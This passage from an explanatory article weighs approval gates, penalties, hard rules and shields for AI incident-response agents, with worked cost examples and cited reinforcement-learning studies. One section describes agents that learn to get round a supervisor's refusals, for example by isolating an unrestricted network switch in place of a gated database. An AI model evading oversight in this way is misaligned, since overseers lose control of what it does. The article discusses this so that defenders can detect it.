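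A high volume of requests makes careful review harder. An analyst who receives 200 requests in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, even without breaks or other work. If a proper check takes five minutes, the analyst has to rush or leave more than half of the requests unanswered. If nearly every earlier request was correct, the analyst may also be tempted to assume that the next one is too. Psychologists call such excessive trust in a machine's recommendations automation bias.

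The reviewer can also make the same mistake as the agent if both rely on the same evidence. In November 2026, Darktrace introduced a connection that lets an AI assistant show an analyst alerts one at a time, with a summary of each and a proposed response to confirm. This could save time, but if an attacker has planted convincing false entries in the logs, the assistant may repeat them in its summary, and the analyst will see a reasonable case for isolating a healthy server. To catch the error, the analyst needs evidence the attacker can't alter, such as what the server's owner says over the phone.

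### Getting a decision sooner

A company can give its approval before an attack. Under TeamViewer's set-up instructions for a managed security service, customers specify whether the provider may isolate machines on their behalf. A single answer covers both workstations and servers, which is simple but doesn't let customers treat the two differently.

More specific conditions would be safer. At the wholesaler, the operations manager could let the agent isolate the machine that prints delivery labels if that machine is visibly encrypting files, but only between 18:00 and 06:00 and for no more than an hour. The manager can consider this carefully on a quiet afternoon, and the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer at night. This also follows NIST's advice to write down in advance the criteria for choosing a response. The manager has to review the conditions regularly, though, because the overnight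 permission would become dangerous if the warehouse started a night shift.

Another option is to act immediately and have a person review the action afterwards. Darktrace's *To be XOR not to be* describes a second incident that a customer's approval setting allowed to continue. Without that setting, the product would have blocked the device's outgoing connections for one hour. A time limit reduces the harm of a mistake. If losing a production server for an hour does twice as much harm as a correct isolation does good, instead of 20 times as much, the break-even probability falls from 95% to 67%.

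But a quick reversal doesn't always prevent a long outage, as Google's nine-minute suspension of Railway showed. Temporary containment therefore best suits machines that the company knows it can reconnect without a long recovery. The attacker may also regain access if the time limit expires before anyone reviews the case.

Agents can also send fewer requests, with better evidence in each, by searching the logs before asking, dropping requests that turn out to have a harmless explanation, and combining those that concern the same attack. In the queueing example, cutting the number of requests from ten an hour to five would reduce the average time to a decision from 30 minutes to about nine. If the analyst then spent seven minutes on each request instead of five, to check it more carefully, the average would still be only about 17 minutes.

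## Which combination of rules and penalties costs least?

For an important server, the cheapest policy is often to block part of its traffic immediately and ask a person before isolating the server. But any of the five policies compared below can be cheapest, depending on how much an outage costs, how fast attackers move and how carefully people review requests.

### Five policies for the same 100 alerts

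In this invented example, a company receives 100 alerts a month, 80 about workstations and 20 about servers. In each group, 40% are real attacks. The response agent isolates the machine in 90% of the real attacks and 25% of the false alarms. A missed attack costs 10 points on a workstation and 60 on a server. Isolating a healthy workstation costs 1 point. Isolating a healthy server costs C points, where C could be 20 for a minor server or 200 for one that many services need.

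The workstations account for 44 points under every policy. The agent misses 3.2 of the 32 real attacks, which adds 32 points, and isolates 12 healthy machines, which adds 12.

The servers have 8 real attacks and 12 false alarms. If the company leaves the agent unchanged, it misses 0.8 attacks and isolates 3 healthy servers. The total cost is

44 + 0.8 × 60 + 3 × C,

which is 152 points when C = 20 and 692 when C = 200.

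The company could instead forbid the agent from isolating servers, which leaves all 8 attacks unanswered. Or it could retrain the agent with a stronger disruption penalty, so that it contains 75% of real server cases and 10% of false ones.

With an approval gate, the agent asks a reviewer before it isolates a server. It makes 7.2 correct requests and 3 false ones, and reviewers approve all the correct requests and 10% of the false ones. In 30% of the correct requests (2.16 attacks), the attack spreads before anyone answers, and the company loses as much as if the agent had missed it.

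In the last policy, the agent also applies a narrow block to all 3 healthy servers while it waits. The block prevents 70% of that spread, so 0.65 attacks get through instead of 2.16. Its disruption penalty is a tenth of the penalty for isolation.

| Server policy | Attacks missed or too late | Healthy servers isolated | Total cost, C = 20 | Total cost, C = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent unchanged | 0.8 | 3 | 152 | 692 |
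| Isolation forbidden | 8 | 0 | 524 | 524 |
| Stronger penalty | 2 | 1.2 | 188 | 404 |
| Approval gate | 2.96 | 0.3 | 227.6 | 281.6 |
| Approval gate with narrow block | 1.45 | 0.3, plus 3 narrow blocks | 142.9 | 250.9 |

The narrow block ranks first whether C is 20 or 200. At the higher value, the unchanged agent falls from second place to last, and the plain gate rises from fourth to second. Waiting for approval adds 129.6 points of attack damage in both cases, but it prevents 54 points of disruption when C = 20 and 540 when C = 200.

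### What the ranking depends on

If C is below about 16, the unchanged agent is cheapest, because the attacks that spread during review cost more than the outages. Between about 16 and 300, the gate with a narrow block is cheapest. Above about 300, the plain gate is cheapest, because even a narrow block on a healthy server costs too much. Above about 1,000, the company should forbid isolation, because reviewers still occasionally approve a mistaken isolation.

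The stronger penalty never costs least under these assumptions, but when C = 200 it would, beating both gates, if reviewers approved more than about 36% of false requests. When C = 20, the narrow block beats the unchanged agent by only 9 points, and that lead disappears if reviewers wrongly reject one real request in 40.

Review speed matters too. In the simple model used earlier for review delays, a 30% chance of spread corresponds to an average review time of about 12 minutes if the average breakout time is 29 minutes. For the plain gate to beat the unchanged agent when C = 20, reviewers would have to answer in about four minutes.

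The assumption that 40% of server alerts are real is probably the most generous one. If only 4% are real and C = 200, forbidding isolation costs 48 points, the plain gate 114 and the gate with a narrow block 201, counting the servers alone. False alarms now account for most of the cost, and there are few attacks to stop. Forbidding isolation is the cheapest policy whenever fewer than about 12% of server alerts are real.

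The example leaves out the reviewers' time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes it in a formula for the expected cost of each action:

r × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa).

Here a is the share of actions that an agent takes without review, r is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β allows for errors that lead to further errors. The best value of a is 78% when h is about a third of r, and 8% when h is 0.8 of r. When h exceeds r, a person should review every action.

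For a response agent, r should also include the damage done while the agent waits. In the five-policy example, that comes to 12.7 points per request. Each review prevents an average of 5.3 points of disruption when C = 20 and 53 when C = 200, so the plain gate is worth having only at the higher value of C. A single value of h for all actions would hide this difference between servers.

Canale compared similar policies in a simulation with 73 attack cases. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under another, a language model immediately isolated the target when the model was at least 80% confident of an attack. It closed alerts it judged benign and passed the rest to a person.

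| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was faster but contained about half as many attacks, partly because the model dismissed alerts about real attacks. Letting the model isolate machines did not cause those misses, so a company could still allow it while having people check the dismissed alerts. That would take many more than six reviews a day.

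The model took 16 actions a day, of which 2 hit harmless targets, such as an engineer who was working on an incident. Raising the threshold to 95% confidence cut this to 14 actions, with 1.3 wrongful. The stricter threshold therefore gave up roughly two correct automatic actions for each wrongful one it avoided. In the invented example, the stronger penalty gives up only two correct containments for every three false ones it avoids, which may be optimistic. (Canale's model passed uncertain cases to a person, so a delayed response was still possible.)

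### Penalties and a hard limit in CAGE 4

In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) combined penalties with a hard rule in CAGE 4, where five agents defend a network for 500 steps. Each episode had budgets of 50 restores, 10 restores made without a visible alert, and 20 firewall changes.

The training algorithm adjusted the penalties with Lagrange multipliers after each batch of episodes. Within each episode, the hard rule blocked any action that would draw on a budget the agents had already used up.

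| Agents | Average restores per episode | Episodes with more than 50 restores |
|---|---|---|
| No budgets | 355.4 | 100% |
| Penalties and hard rule | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Fuller version | 48.2 | 13.8% |

The fuller version also estimated how a compromise might spread, gave extra weight to the worst episodes in training, and penalised the agents slightly when the shield overrode them. It used far more of its restore budget. Silva describes it as a less conservative trade-off between security and disruption.

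This is the best evidence so far that the two methods work together, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. A limit of 50 restores could not by itself have lowered the average to 15.5. The learned penalties may have done so, or the agents may have reached the separate limit of 10 restores without an alert. Training one group with only the penalties and another with only the hard rule would separate the two effects.

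Meeting the budgets also doesn't show that the agents defended the network well, since an agent that did nothing for 500 steps would meet all three.

The hard rule probably let some episodes exceed the limit because the five agents act at the same time. When the agents have made 49 restores in total, the rule still allows each of them one more, so they can reach 54.

A more serious weakness is that an attacker could use up the budget. If false alarms early in an episode lead the agents to make 50 restores, they can't restore anything when the real attack comes. Silva says a deployed system would need an escalation path for this. A company could, for example, let a person grant more restores.

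### What an agent learns from a refusal

Suppose the furniture wholesaler's agent tries to isolate the database during training, but a filter makes it wait instead, and the episode goes well. The designer has to decide whether to credit the attempted isolation or the wait.

If the algorithm assigns the reward to the isolation that the agent proposed, the agent may learn that proposing it is harmless. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on. That may not matter much with an automatic filter, but with an approval gate, such an agent would fill the reviewers' queue with pointless requests.

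If the algorithm credits waiting, the agent learns about the action the software executed but gets no signal that the isolation it proposed was wrong. Silva chose this method and acknowledges that it can bias training. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, recommend crediting the proposed action when the training algorithm learns only from its current policy, as PPO does. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared several options and found that adding a penalty whenever the filter changed an action worked best.

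Dutta and colleagues' response agent also received a penalty for rejected actions. But a penalty that is too large can stop an agent from making useful requests. Suppose a correct server isolation earns 1 point and a false one loses 20, and reviewers approve every real request and 10% of false ones. If each refusal costs R points, and the agent is right with probability p, the expected reward for asking is

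p − (1 − p) × (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × R).

If refusals carry no penalty, the agent should ask when p is above 67%. Without a reviewer, it would need to be 95% sure before isolating the server. If the penalty for a refusal is 20 points, the same as for a false isolation, the agent should ask only when p is above 95%. At that level it is sure enough to act alone, so the company would get little from having a reviewer. The penalty for a refusal should roughly match the cost of the reviewer's time, which is usually far less than the cost of an outage.

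Penalties for refusals could also make the agent less likely to isolate a server when it needs to. Zabounidis and colleagues found a similar effect for invalid actions in the game Craftax, where going down a staircase is impossible almost everywhere but essential for progress. Without a mask, the probability of choosing that action on an actual staircase fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01%, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames of training.

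Some agents may also look for a way around the refusal. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses common learning algorithms when a supervisor can change an agent's actions. Some algorithms ignore the changes, while others learn to avoid those that reduce their reward. If an agent using the second kind of algorithm loses points for requesting to isolate the database, but can isolate the network switch without approval, it could learn to isolate the switch instead. Whenever refusals fall, a company should therefore check whether disruption has moved to other machines.

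### How filters and penalties combine outside cyber defence

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ran a more detailed test with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. A filter changed any unsafe command to a nearby safe one. During training, the drone lost points according to the size of each correction, multiplied by a weight. Every training episode started from a safe position. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The highest possible score was 250.

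| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit, no filter | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
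| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The filter almost eliminated violations during training, and the penalty alone did not come close. Combining the two also gave slightly better scores when the filter stayed on. But drones trained with a small correction weight could hardly follow the path without the filter. Raising the weight to 10 mostly fixed this and lowered the score with the filter by less than 2%.

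Even then, results without the filter varied widely between runs, and every version broke some limits. The safe starting positions may also explain part of the improvement. An engineer who trained a response agent this way would still need to keep the filter on, but a moderate penalty would make a filter failure less harmful.

When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the action mask from their best masked agents in the game Craftax, the average score fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Agents that had also learned to predict which actions were possible scored 43.2 when those predictions replaced the mask.

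Earlier work on simulated control tasks supports this. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) concludes that training with a safety monitor always risks making the agent dependent on it. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents had to control a machine while sending as few commands as possible. Removing both the safety override and its penalty shortened the average time between commands from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, and by 46% for a cart balancing a pole, even though the agents were still rewarded for stability.

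A penalty alone may not be enough either. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the unshielded agent kept breaking the safety rule even though it lost a point each time, while agents with the same penalty and a shield seldom broke it. In another test, the unshielded agent never learned to escape an opponent that chased it. This second test is closer to incident response, although its shield knew the game's rules exactly.

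### Dividing the work

These results suggest that rules and penalties suit different outcomes. A hard rule suits an outcome that the company can't accept and an engineer can define exactly, such as having fewer than two web servers running. The agent doesn't have to learn such a rule, and a badly trained agent can't break it. Rules can also perform well on their own. Silva reports that in the published CAGE 4 results, the best hand-written defender averaged −113 and the best learned one −193.

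Penalties work better than hard constraints for choosing among permitted actions. No engineer can list in advance which of 80 workstation alerts justify isolation, and a mistake carries a penalty of only one point. The agent can weigh the evidence, and a penalty can teach it to revoke a session before it disables an account. Because the penalty doesn't have to prevent a disaster, a designer can keep it in proportion to the reward and avoid the training problems that very large penalties cause.

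Requiring approval makes sense when a mistake would be expensive and the company can safely wait or use a narrow block to gain time. Isolating a production server usually calls for approval. The company can stop requiring it for a type of server once it has measured how often the agent is wrong about that type and how long reviewers take.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends a similar order for AI agents in general. Software first blocks forbidden actions, then approves low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. The framework sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. With too few categories, the software would block safe actions, but too many would be hard to maintain.

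For a response agent, the harm caused by delay should be a separate criterion. Wiping a database server is hard to reverse but can often wait until morning, while isolating it is easier to reverse and may have to happen within minutes. Sorting actions by reversibility and damage alone would send both to the same queue.

### An attack that defeats this division

Suppose the wholesaler's database, invoice program and website run as virtual machines on one physical server. Isolating the server would stop all three for four hours, so the company forbids the agent from isolating it. At 02:10 an intruder takes control of the server remotely. If nobody intervenes, the intruder will start encrypting the virtual machines in ten minutes, and recovering them will take five days. The agent tries blocking individual connections, but the intruder switches to a new one each time.

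The rule is simple and the software enforces it perfectly, but it forbids an action rather than the long outages the company fears. It therefore prevents a four-hour outage but allows one of 120 hours.

An approval gate would help only some of the time. If review times average 12 minutes and follow the same distribution as before, there is a 43% chance that nobody answers within ten minutes.

A shield that forbids any state in which all three services are offline would not solve the problem either, because both isolation and waiting lead to that state. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that a shielded agent needs a default policy for cases where no action is safe. If the default is to wait, the company has the longer of the two outages.

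In this case the penalty would have worked better than the rule. Isolation causes four hours of downtime whether or not the intruder is real, and it prevents 120 hours if the intruder is real and isolation works. An agent that minimised expected downtime would isolate the server once the probability of an attack passed 4/120, or about 3%. The company had forbidden isolation because the outage seemed intolerable, without comparing it with the outage an attack could cause.

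The company could add an exception in advance, allowing isolation if someone logs in to the server from an unknown machine and starts shutting down virtual machines. An attacker who learned of the exception could imitate those signs to cause a four-hour outage. On these figures, the exception is still worth having as long as at least one trigger in 30 is real. The company could also move some of the virtual machines to a second physical server, so that isolating either server wouldn't stop all of them.
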